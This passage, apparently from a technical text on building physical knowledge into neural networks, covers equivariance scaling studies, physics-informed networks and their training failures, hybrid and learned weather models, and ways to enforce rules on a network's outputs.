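*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) measured the two savings separately on simulated collisions, in scenes of three to ten rigid objects. It compared a standard transformer with one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Both networks received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted their positions at the next.

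To measure the saving in data, the researchers fixed the computing budget and varied the amount of distinct training data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens. Each token was one face of an object's surface. The equivariant network performed better even with the most data, and its advantage grew as the amount of data decreased. Augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer made thousands of passes through a small dataset.

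To measure the saving in computing, they supplied practically unlimited data and varied the budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. They summarised the results as scaling laws, fitted formulas for how error falls as data, model size or computing grows. With C operations, the lowest achievable losses were

standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss was about half the standard network's at every budget. The exponents that set how fast each loss falls were too close to distinguish statistically, so the advantage did not clearly grow or shrink with scale.

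This result measures operations rather than training time. Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same operation count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, partly because their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. By their formula, the standard transformer needs about 13 times the computing to halve its loss, so a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the equivariant network's advantage.

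Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that does grow with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, using 34 million examples, each used once. The exponents below show how fast the loss fell with more data and with more computing. The last column is calculated from the computing exponent.

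| Network | Treatment of rotation | Data exponent | Computing exponent | Computing needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learned from data | 0.31 | 0.142 | about 130 times as much |
| EGNN | Built in, using arrows | 0.39 | 0.173 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.255 | about 15 times |
| eSEN | Built in, using finer directional detail | 0.75 | 0.403 | about 6 times |

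Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking when they measured training time on identical hardware, which answers the objection about operation counts. They conclude that designers should not leave a network to learn such a basic symmetry, especially at large scale.

But symmetry alone cannot explain these differences. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their computing exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, while EGNN's exponent differs from the unconstrained network's by only 0.031. Within eSEN, raising the level of directional detail improved the exponent further without making the network more symmetric. Much of the gain seems to come from representing directions and the arrangement of neighbouring atoms in more detail. The unconstrained network was also a basic design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because training became unstable as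 they grew, and every network had to fit on a single graphics processor.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a soft constraint, which added the error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to the loss. Unlike the penalty for breaking Newton's law of cooling, this one needs the true answer for every copy, so it works much like augmentation. Each step took six times as much computing, and the computing exponent stayed at about 0.14. The network used data slightly more efficiently, but not enough to make up for the extra computing. They acknowledge that other penalties may do better. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), for example, trains a transformer with an objective that encourages equivariance in its internal features.

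Augmentation was more useful when data were scarce. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks for 100 passes on only 1% of the molecules. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfit, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. With augmentation, it improved with the same exponent as on fresh data, but it did not catch up with eSEN, whose lead continued to grow as compute increased.

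The networks in these comparisons all differ in more than their symmetry. Gerhartz and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same architecture. In one, each atom had its own axes, which gives exact equivariance. In the other, all atoms shared one randomly chosen set of axes, which amounts to data augmentation. The equivariant version's error fell faster as the training set grew. But with little data, the augmented version sometimes had the lower error, as in an earlier study of a different architecture and dataset. This contradicts the common expectation that built-in knowledge helps most when data are scarcest.

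### The bitter lesson

An advantage at today's scale may not last. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher. But researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, even though its price falls exponentially. Hand-built knowledge then becomes an obstacle because it complicates the method and takes time that could have gone into making it scale.

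One of Sutton's examples is chess. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go and computer vision.

Sutton's essay is ambiguous about symmetry. He lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things that researchers should not build in, but he also says that modern vision networks use only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", and convolution itself builds in a symmetry. His case is strongest against theories of how people think, which were incomplete and partly wrong. His objection that the contents of minds are endlessly complex applies less to rotational symmetry, because three numbers specify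 any rotation in space and the laws governing a molecule's energy do not depend on its orientation.

If the bitter lesson holds for equivariance, unconstrained networks will catch up with equivariant ones as data and computing grow. The collision experiments showed no clear sign of this, and the molecular scaling laws suggested that the gap would widen instead. But the collision experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used.

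AlphaFold 3, a 2024 system that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is the best-known evidence in Sutton's favour. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used augmentation instead, as did the developers of a system that predicts the shapes of small molecules. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but not how much extra data or computing this required.

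More direct evidence comes from PET (Point-Edge Transformer), a molecular network that learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a version with 730 million parameters. It scored 0.924 out of a possible 1 on a benchmark for identifying stable materials, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. It also had the lowest error of the five leading open models on a measure of atomic vibrations. For these results, the researchers averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations, but this significantly changed only the predicted atomic positions.

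Bigi and colleagues also trained a smaller version of PET on a standard collection of drug-like molecules, peptides and water. Its energy errors were lower than eSEN's on all seven subsets, and its force errors were lower on five. PET made three times as many passes through the data as eSEN because it had to learn the symmetry, but each pass took less computing because its architecture is simpler. From the networks' running speeds, Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computing was about the same.

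This is hard to reconcile with a general law that unconstrained networks scale worse. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured one simple unconstrained network over a single pass through the data, whereas PET is a more capable design trained for many passes. The exponents they measured are better interpreted as properties of particular architectures. However, the PET results come from the group that develops PET, and a benchmark of trained models does not show which would improve faster with more computing.

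### The cost of exactness, and which symmetries a network can learn

Small departures from symmetry can change a result qualitatively. At high temperatures, the atoms of titanium sit at the corners and centres of cubes. This arrangement is unstable at zero temperature, but an exactly equivariant network predicts perfectly balanced forces, so the crystal stays in it, like a pencil standing on its point. When Bigi and colleagues used PET to let the crystal settle into a lower-energy arrangement, the model's slight asymmetry tipped it out of the cubic one. That may be an advantage, since the cubic arrangement was unstable, but it can cause problems for software that classifies crystals by their symmetry. When the researchers let about 257,000 structures settle, the standard test detected the original symmetry in only 70% of them, or 88% with a looser tolerance.

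*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) examines a different drawback of exact symmetry, the computation needed to represent quantities that vary finely with direction. Physicists measure this fineness by angular order, which is 0 for an energy, 1 for a force and 6 or more for some descriptions of electrons. In a straightforward implementation, the computation needed for tensor products grows with the sixth power of the highest order that the network represents, so doubling the order multiplies the computation by 64. Designers therefore usually stop at order 4 and build higher orders by combining lower ones.

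This shortcut can leave a network unable to represent the right function, even when it obeys a true symmetry perfectly. Abbott and colleagues trained MACE, an equivariant network, on one slightly disordered gold crystal and tested it on 99 others. It could fit the higher-order quantities that it had to build from lower-order ones, but on new crystals its predictions were often no better than predicting zero. In a perfectly regular crystal of this kind, the lower-order features cancel out, leaving nothing to combine. Versions that represented all the necessary orders directly did generalise, but they needed more computation.

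The amount of compute PET needs does not depend on angular order. In experiments on several molecular properties, Abbott and colleagues found that larger versions were more accurate and closer to symmetric. They matched or beat the published reference models while running faster, and the remaining asymmetry had little effect on most physical quantities calculated from the predictions.

Specialised equivariant operations also take more work to develop and debug than augmentation, which needs only a few lines of code. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that the time people spend on such work is often the main bottleneck in large industrial projects. As a compromise, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, recommend diagnosing where an unconstrained network fails to learn a symmetry,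 then building in only the minimum needed to correct the failure.

A network needs more altered copies of an example to learn some symmetries than others. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many it would need for each symmetry, assuming that a molecule's energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (a hundred-millionth of a millimetre).

- **Mirror images.** Two versions of each structure are enough, the original and its inversion.
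- **Rotations.** An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² square ångströms. Dividing that by 0.1² gives about 20,000 rotations. This is feasible, especially since large datasets already contain similar arrangements facing different ways.
- **Shifts in space.** A repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide needs about a million shifts, and a molecule that can be anywhere needs infinitely many.
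- **Renumbering the atoms.** The order in which a file lists the atoms should not affect the energy. An atom with 30 neighbours has 30! possible orderings, or about 3 × 10³².

No dataset could cover the last of these, and almost all modern molecular networks build in the symmetries under both renumbering and shifts. PET does too, so even this "unconstrained" network learns only the symmetries that are practical to teach through data.

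## Using scientific equations as a penalty or as part of the model

Rotational symmetry determines how the forces on a molecule turn when the molecule turns, but not how strong they are. A differential equation specifies far more. It relates a quantity's rate of change to its current value, so a starting state is usually enough to determine all later states. The two main ways to give a neural network such an equation are to add a penalty to the loss for breaking it, and to put a solver for it inside the model so that training only has to find what the equation leaves out.

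### Newton's law of cooling as a penalty

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, outputs the solution of an equation directly and trains with a penalty for breaking it. For the coffee, it takes the minutes since pouring, t, and outputs a temperature, T̂(t). The residual is the amount by which a prediction breaks Newton's law:

r(t) = dT̂/dt + k × (T̂(t) − 20)

where k is the cooling constant, 0.05 per minute.

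The training program evaluates the residual at chosen moments called collocation points. It can calculate the slope dT̂/dt exactly because the network is a formula built from simple operations. The loss is the average squared error on the readings plus λ times the average squared residual, where λ is a weight the designer chooses. If k is unknown, training can adjust it along with the network's own parameters.

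The earlier one-parameter model, T̂ = 90 − w × t, can stand in for the network to show how the two terms interact. With w at 2 and a single reading at ten minutes, the slope of its data term was −150. Suppose the only collocation point is at one hour, where the model predicts a temperature of −30 °C, falling by 2 degrees a minute. The residual is −2 + 0.05 × (−50) = −4.5, and the slope of its square with respect to w is +36.

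Raising w therefore reduces the error on the reading, while lowering it reduces the violation of the law. With λ = 1, the combined slope is −114, so training raises w and the line violates Newton's law more. With λ = 5, the combined slope is +30, so training lowers w and the line misses the reading by more. A real network can bend to match Newton's curve, where both terms are nearly zero whatever the value of λ. But it has to get there in small steps, and along the way reducing one term can increase the other.

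### The equation inside the model

The alternative starts from a solver, a program that moves forward through time in small steps. With steps of one minute, it calculates

next temperature = current temperature − k × (current temperature − 20)

Here k is the only adjustable number. If k starts at 0.03, ten steps take the coffee from 90 °C to 71.6 °C, which is 9.1 degrees above the reading. The program also calculates that raising k by 0.01 would lower the prediction by about 5 degrees. Training raises k until the prediction matches the reading, at about 0.049. The remaining difference from 0.05 arises because one-minute steps are slightly too coarse. This approach is called differentiable physics or differentiable programming because the program must be able to calculate how the solver's output changes with numbers such as k. The model cannot produce the parabola that predicts the coffee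 will reheat, so the law acts as a hard constraint.

A hybrid model adds a network for whatever the equation omits. For a cup on a warming plate, it might be

dT/dt = −k × (T − 20) + g(T, t)

where g is a small neural network that learns the effect of the plate. The designer has to limit g, because it is flexible enough to imitate the cooling term as well. Setting k to 0 and g to −0.05 × (T − 20) gives exactly the same temperatures as setting k to 0.05 and g to 0. The predictions would be right, but k would no longer be the cooling rate.

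### Why the penalty often trains badly

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that PINNs fail on some very easy problems. One was a wave that slides around a loop at a constant speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β × ∂u/∂x = 0

The wave started as sin(x), so the exact solution is sin(x − βt). The network received only the equation, the starting wave and the condition that the two ends of the loop match. It learned slow waves well but failed on faster ones.

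| Wave speed β | Error with ordinary training | Error when the speed rose gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The last column shows the results when Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained the same network on a slow wave first and then on progressively faster ones. The success of this method shows that the network could represent the solution, and that ordinary training had failed to find it. When they plotted the loss around the trained networks, the surface was smooth for slow waves and increasingly rugged for fast ones. A larger λ made the surface more rugged. A smaller λ smoothed it, but the network's output then no longer satisfied the equation, so tuning this weight changed the error without solving the problem.

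Several things make the penalty hard to train. One, which Krishnapriyan and colleagues cite from earlier work, is that the gradients of the two terms can differ greatly in size. Training then improves the term with the larger gradients and barely improves the other. The balance can depend even on the unit of time. Measuring the coffee's cooling in seconds instead of minutes makes every residual 60 times smaller and its square 3,600 times smaller, so a weight that worked before would leave the law with almost no influence.

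Derivatives make this worse because they amplify the random ripples in a network's output early in training. A ripple of 0.1 degrees that repeats every minute hardly affects the temperature, but its second derivative reaches about 4 and its fourth about 156. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) found that equations with high-order derivatives amplify such noise in the gradients, particularly in the early stages.

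Stiff equations, which combine very fast and very slow processes, also cause difficulty. Suppose the model also includes the metal tip of the thermometer, which adjusts a thousand times faster than the coffee cools. A steady error of one degree produces a residual a thousand times larger for the tip than for the coffee, and a penalty a million times larger. Training would concentrate on the tip, although people want to know the coffee's temperature. Krishnapriyan and colleagues cite a failure of this kind with the equations of chemical reactions.

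A low penalty does not guarantee a correct solution either. In a 20 °C room, coffee that stays at 20 °C satisfies Newton's law. If the only reading is the starting temperature of 90 °C, a network's prediction can drop to 20 °C between two collocation points and stay there. The residual is then zero at every moment the program checks.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues' other remedy was to divide time into short segments and start each from the solution at the end of the previous one. In one of the harder cases of a chemical that reacts and spreads, this cut the error from 94% to 2.4%. It also makes the PINN more like the conventional solvers it was meant to replace, which step through time too.

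*FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that training stops early because the arithmetic is too coarse. Neural networks usually calculate with about seven significant digits, while scientific solvers use 64-bit numbers, which have about sixteen. The paper argues that the failed network lies in the same basin of the loss as the true solution, whereas Krishnapriyan and colleagues had described training as stuck in a poor local minimum. If so, more precise arithmetic would fix many of these failures without a new training method, though calculation would be slower. It would not make a penalty apply at moments without a collocation point.

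### Weak baselines

A PINN that trains well may still be a poor way to solve an equation, because conventional solvers are fast and accurate. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and claimed to outperform a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) had compared their method with a weak baseline, such as an outdated solver or one run at a needlessly fine resolution. The review also found widespread signs that researchers leave negative results unreported.

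The review covers machine learning for fluid equations in general, so the 79% is not a failure rate for PINNs. But it means published speed-ups in this field are weak evidence unless the comparison included a good solver. Later checks of weather forecasting found that the choice of comparison had instead made learned models look worse than they were.

### Three methods on a model of a power grid

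Kang, Kim and Yun (2026), in *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models*, studied both uses of an equation, and a learned model without one, on a simulated generator connected to a large grid. The generator's rotor swings around a resting angle like a weight on a spring. With δ as the angle, the equation is

M × d²δ/dt² + D × dδ/dt + S × sin δ = P

where M is the inertia, D is the damping, S is the strength of the grid's pull and P is the mechanical power supplied.

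The first model was a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that takes the rotor's current angle and speed and outputs their rates of change. A solver uses those rates to compute the next state. The network has to learn the equation's form from data, although the designers built in the assumption that the present state determines what happens next. The second model was a physics-informed neural network (PINN), and the third put the true equation inside the solver and learned only M and D.

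No task included all three. The table shows the average errors in prediction and in identifying the two constants.

| Task | Learned | Penalty | Built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the angle, strongly damped swings | 0.5% | 2.1% | not tested |
| Predict the angle, lasting swings | 4.3% | 27% | not tested |
| Find the inertia, exact data | not tested | 0.17% | 0.002% |
| Find the inertia, 5% noise | not tested | 0.33% | 0.16% |
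| Find the damping, exact data | not tested | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Find the damping, 5% noise | not tested | 2.4% | 23% |

In the prediction task, both models trained on the first ten seconds and forecast twenty. The model without the equation did better, but the test was harder for the PINN. A PINN learns a curve over time, so the second ten seconds lay outside its training range. The learned model works from the rotor's state, and the later swings were smaller versions of the earlier ones. According to the listed settings, the PINN also received no measurements, only the equation and the starting state. Since the penalty needs no data, the researchers could have placed collocation points in the second ten seconds as well.

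When the task was to identify the constants, building in the equation gave the better estimate of inertia at every noise level, and training converged faster because it had only two numbers to find. With noisy data, however, the PINN's estimate of damping was better by a factor of almost ten. Damping has little effect on the motion, so noise easily hides it. Kang and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the PINN's network absorbed some of the noise by bending its curve, whereas the built-in model could respond only by changing M or D.

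The control task was to steady the rotor after a disturbance, using a standard formula that turns a model of the system into a correction rule. Kang and colleagues left the PINN out of this test because it does not supply the rates of change that the formula needs. For the built-in model, they used constants estimated from the noisy data, including a damping value that was 24% too high. The controlled angle still differed by only 0.3%, and the speed by 2.8%, from the results with the true constants. The learned model gave a correction rule within 0.36% of the ideal one. The two models' results can't be compared directly because the generator's settings differed and the learned model trained on clean data from four levels of power.

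Kang and colleagues recommend building an equation into the model when people trust it, and learning from data when the equation is unknown. Their evidence comes from one small system. They did not compare any of the three models with established engineering methods for estimating such constants, so the study cannot show that a neural approach was worth using.

### Forecasting the weather with and without the equations

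The same choice arises in weather forecasting, at a far larger scale. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of fluid motion and heat on supercomputers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading model of this kind. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so the centre also runs an ensemble of 50 slightly different forecasts.

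Many clouds and turbulent motions are smaller than a grid cell, so conventional models approximate their effects with hand-made formulas. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model Google published in 2024, learns these effects instead. A solver calculates the large-scale movement of the air. At each step, a neural network takes one vertical column of the atmosphere at a time and adds the effects of clouds, radiation and other processes that the solver leaves out, much as g was added to the coffee equation. Because the solver is differentiable, the network can be trained through it by comparing forecasts with the actual weather.

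Purely learned models have no equations of motion. FourCastNet, for example, is a network M with parameters θ that takes the state of the atmosphere, x, and outputs the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that such models, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones. The AI models have also been more accurate on many ordinary measures.

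### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The equations of motion apply to storms of any strength, but a learned model has only its examples. To test how much this matters, Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on data that left out every moment when sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones and a quarter of the data. They then tested the network on 20 Category 5 storms with pressures below 970 hectopascals. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept.

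Both comparison versions forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast that Hurricane Lee in 2023 would be a moderate Category 3 storm, but Lee reached Category 5. A forecaster could not have detected this problem from the usual scores, because all three versions performed about equally on global weather and on weaker storms. Their predicted storm tracks were also similar.

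The data without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from a different process, and their winds relate to pressure differently. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the network could still forecast some Category 5 storms there because it had learned from tropical storms in the other ocean.

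It is tempting to conclude that the network needed more physics, but one result counts against a simple version of that remedy. In a real cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the wind and pressure approximately satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is the acceleration of gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance whether or not it had trained on strong storms. The version that forecast Category 5 storms well was no more physically consistent than the one that failed. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that a penalty for breaking the balance might not improve forecasts of unseen storms.

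A hybrid might do better, since its solver computes the large-scale winds from the equations. But its learned part, which includes the release of heat in clouds that drives a tropical cyclone, would still have to extrapolate. Sun and colleagues said that NeuralGCM's ability to forecast unseen storms still needed thorough investigation. Conventional models are not limited by the strongest storm on record, but they too have trouble with intensity. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that global models are too coarse to resolve a storm's core, and the finer models that can do so cover a limited region and predict tracks less well.

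### Record-breaking weather and fair comparisons

Learned models have also been tested on real record-breaking weather. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that three of them underestimated how often local records would be broken and by how much. Two later groups dispute what this shows about extrapolation, because each of those models produced a single forecast, which training can pull towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm's winds are equally likely to reach 40 or 60 metres per second. A forecast of 50 gives the lowest expected squared error, so a network trained on squared error would forecast too low whenever the winds reached 60, even if it had learned the storm's behaviour perfectly. A single run of a conventional model simulates one possible outcome, so it isn't pulled towards the middle in this way.

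Newer learned models produce ensembles and often train on a different score:

score = (average distance of the forecasts from the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between forecasts)

For the same storm, two forecasts of 50 score 10 whichever outcome occurs. One forecast of 40 and one of 60 score 10 − ½ × 20 = 0. Lower scores are better, so this removes the reason to predict the average.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such learned ensembles with ECMWF's on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's misses to between 9% and 16%, so much of the gap came from errors that are easy to fix. The learned models still beat the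 corrected forecasts on scores that also count false alarms.

The advantage is less uniform for other kinds of weather. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles on the same year. For records two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold. On wind, three were 16% to 19% better and one was 29% worse. For heat far beyond the old records, the learned models' lead grew to between 55% and 62%, but there were only 28 such cases, and much of the lead came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than ECMWF's. Some rankings also reversed when the researchers changed the dataset they treated as the truth.

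These results are consistent with the experiment on unseen storms. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data, much as FourCastNet could draw on storms from another ocean. The results show that learned models can forecast local records, but not how well they would forecast a storm stronger than any in their global training data.

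### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones is the most successful learned model for hurricanes so far. It predicts global weather in six-hour steps on a grid of about 28 kilometres, and can produce 1,000 possible futures for each storm. Alet and colleagues trained it jointly on about 20 terabytes of global weather data from ECMWF and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which experts compiled and which takes up only about 10 megabytes. Storms are too weak in the global data because the grid smooths out their strongest winds, so the model learns their actual strength from the cyclone database.

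In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted wind speed more accurately than HAFS, a high-resolution physical model that US forecasters use for hurricanes. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

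The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the multi-model averages that guide its official forecasts. DeepMind's model had a prominent success that October, when Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), conventional models first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. A full week before the cyclone formed, it had also predicted that one might. One storm is weak evidence, but Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that DeepMind's model was among the best performers for both track and intensity. He also warned that an individual model's forecasts can change drastically between runs, so human specialists still choose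 and blend them.

Physical models remain useful in that blend. Alet and colleagues compared their learned model with the Center's standard averages of other models on past storms. Adding the learned model to these averages reduced the track error by a mean of 28%. In forecasting intensity, the learned model alone was better than the standard average at short range but worse at long range, and combining the two improved on the standard average by about 6%. Learned and physical models tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the forecasts are combined.

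### Physics that enters through the data

A "purely learned" forecaster still depends on physical equations. FourCastNet and many similar models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. Weather stations and satellites do not measure every point of the atmosphere, so ECMWF produces ERA5 by running a physical model and correcting it towards the observations. Sun and colleagues describe these corrections as relatively small. ECMWF also uses a physical model to estimate the current weather, and WeatherNext Cyclones starts each forecast from that estimate. Wessel and colleagues note that some new models forecast directly from observations, but most learned forecasters still need a physical model to supply their starting point.

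In effect, meteorologists put their equations into the training data, as someone would by simulating ten thousand cups of coffee. The network then learns a fast approximation of the result, which keeps some physical relationships and loses others. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that in two learned models, stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as closely as in the reference data (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, against −0.88). One of the two was trained with a loss that scores each variable and place separately, so the loss did not require this relationship. However, FourCastNet failed to learn the balance between wind and pressure near a storm's centre, although that balance holds in ERA5.

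The network can also learn the physical model's faults. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues tested models trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds. The models located storms better than ECMWF's ensemble, but the range of their wind speeds stayed closer to ERA5's. This does not prove that ERA5 was the cause, but it fits DeepMind's experience that a small set of direct observations corrected a fault in a far larger dataset.

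Equations can also be used to generate training examples missing from the historical record. Giving rare storms more weight in the loss cannot help with storms that are not in the data, so Sun and colleagues suggest using physical models to simulate storms stronger than any in the record and adding them to the training set. It is hard to place a simulated storm in a realistic global atmosphere without teaching the network something physically impossible.

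## Enforcing rules on a network's output

People rarely have an equation for a whole task, but they often know a rule that every answer should obey. For example, a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five, and the shares of a budget must add up to one. Such rules are easy to check, but many different answers can satisfy them.

Networks often break such rules, even when their predictions are fairly accurate. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, trained separate models to predict the risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten, using a large British health study. For over 99% of patients, the neural networks predicted a lower risk for some longer period than for a shorter one. The paper also describes six networks that label road users and traffic lights in video. A set of 243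 written rules specified which combinations of the 41 possible labels make sense, and at least 89% of the predictions broke a rule. One network labelled a traffic light both red and green. Some of the training labels broke the rules too.

### Penalties and adjustable rules

The simplest remedy is a penalty. Suppose the rule is that higher blood pressure never lowers the predicted risk of heart disease. The training program copies a patient's record, raises the blood pressure in the copy and runs the network on both. It then adds to the loss

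penalty = max(0, risk at the lower pressure − risk at the higher pressure)

If the network predicts a 12% risk at a blood pressure of 130 and a 9% risk at 150, the penalty is 3 points. If the predicted risk at 150 is at least as high as at 130, the penalty is zero. Like the physics penalties, this is a soft constraint that needs no measured outcomes, so the program can apply it to any number of invented patients.

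Changing the weight of an ordinary penalty requires retraining the network. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo and Arik, 2022) describes DeepCTRL, a Google method that avoids this retraining. One part of the network learns from the rule and another from the data, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets how much the rule counts. Because α varies randomly during training, users can choose its value afterwards.

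This is useful when a rule holds only as a tendency. Seo and Arik tested the blood-pressure rule on several groups of patients. As α increased, the error rose steadily in a group where most people did not fit the pattern and fell steadily in one where most did. In two mixed groups, an intermediate α worked best. Choosing α well therefore requires some evidence about how closely the new patients follow the rule.

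### Curves that an expert describes

Experts sometimes know the shape of an effect as well as its direction. Concrete gains strength quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly in line with the logarithm of its age. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, train networks to follow such a curve on average. Partial dependence is the network's average output when one input is fixed and the others vary as they do in the data:

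PD(age) = (1/N) × Σ f(age, ingredients of sample i), summed over all N samples

The program calculates the curve's value at 28 days by setting every sample's age to 28 days, keeping the cement, water and other ingredients unchanged, and averaging the predicted strengths. It repeats this for other ages to produce the rest of the curve.

The expert supplies only the form of the desired curve, here a × ln(age) + b. Training minimises

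(1 − λ) × (squared error on the measured strengths) + λ × (squared gap between the network's curve and the expert's)

and refits a and b to the network's curve from time to time.

Claes and colleagues trained networks on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on older concrete. Unconstrained networks failed to continue the curve and made large errors. Applying the penalty only at ages in the training data helped little, and with few samples it made the predictions worse. Applying it at evenly spaced ages across the whole range brought the errors close to those of networks trained on all ages. The pattern was similar when they predicted the acidity of lakes and rivers from their alkalinity.

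The rule helped less when the training data already covered all ages. It reduced errors with 25 samples, but with 100 the unconstrained network was just as accurate.

Both logarithmic curves came from the papers that introduced the datasets, so the "prior" knowledge may partly reflect the data used for testing. Partial dependence can also hide effects because it is an average. An additive that strengthens half of all mixes and weakens the other half equally has the same flat curve as an additive with no effect.

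### Projection onto the allowed answers

A projection layer turns a rule into a hard constraint by replacing each raw output with the nearest one that obeys it:

output = the allowed y that minimises the sum of (yᵢ − rawᵢ)²

Suppose a network outputs shares of 0.7 and 0.5, which must add up to one. The total is 0.2 too high, so the layer subtracts 0.1 from each and returns 0.6 and 0.4. With three shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, subtracting equal amounts would make the last one negative, so the layer sets it to zero and subtracts 0.15 from each of the others. This gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

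Projection is easiest when the allowed set is convex, which means any mixture of two allowed answers is also allowed. Linear equations and upper and lower limits all define convex sets. If the true answer lies in such a set, projection never moves a prediction further from it. If the true shares in the example are 0.55 and 0.45, projection reduces the first error from 0.15 to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.05.

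The rule "red or green, but not both" is not convex, so it carries no such assurance. If the network outputs both labels, deleting either one is an equally small change, but deleting the wrong one makes the output consistent with the rule and more wrong than before. A robot avoiding an obstacle faces a similar difficulty, because it can pass on the left or the right but cannot take the average of the two paths.

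Even convex rules take work to enforce when there are many of them. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) splits the rules into two groups, each easy to project onto, and alternates between them until the answer settles. After any finite number of rounds, the output satisfies the equations but may slightly violate the limits. More rounds make the violation as small as the user wants.

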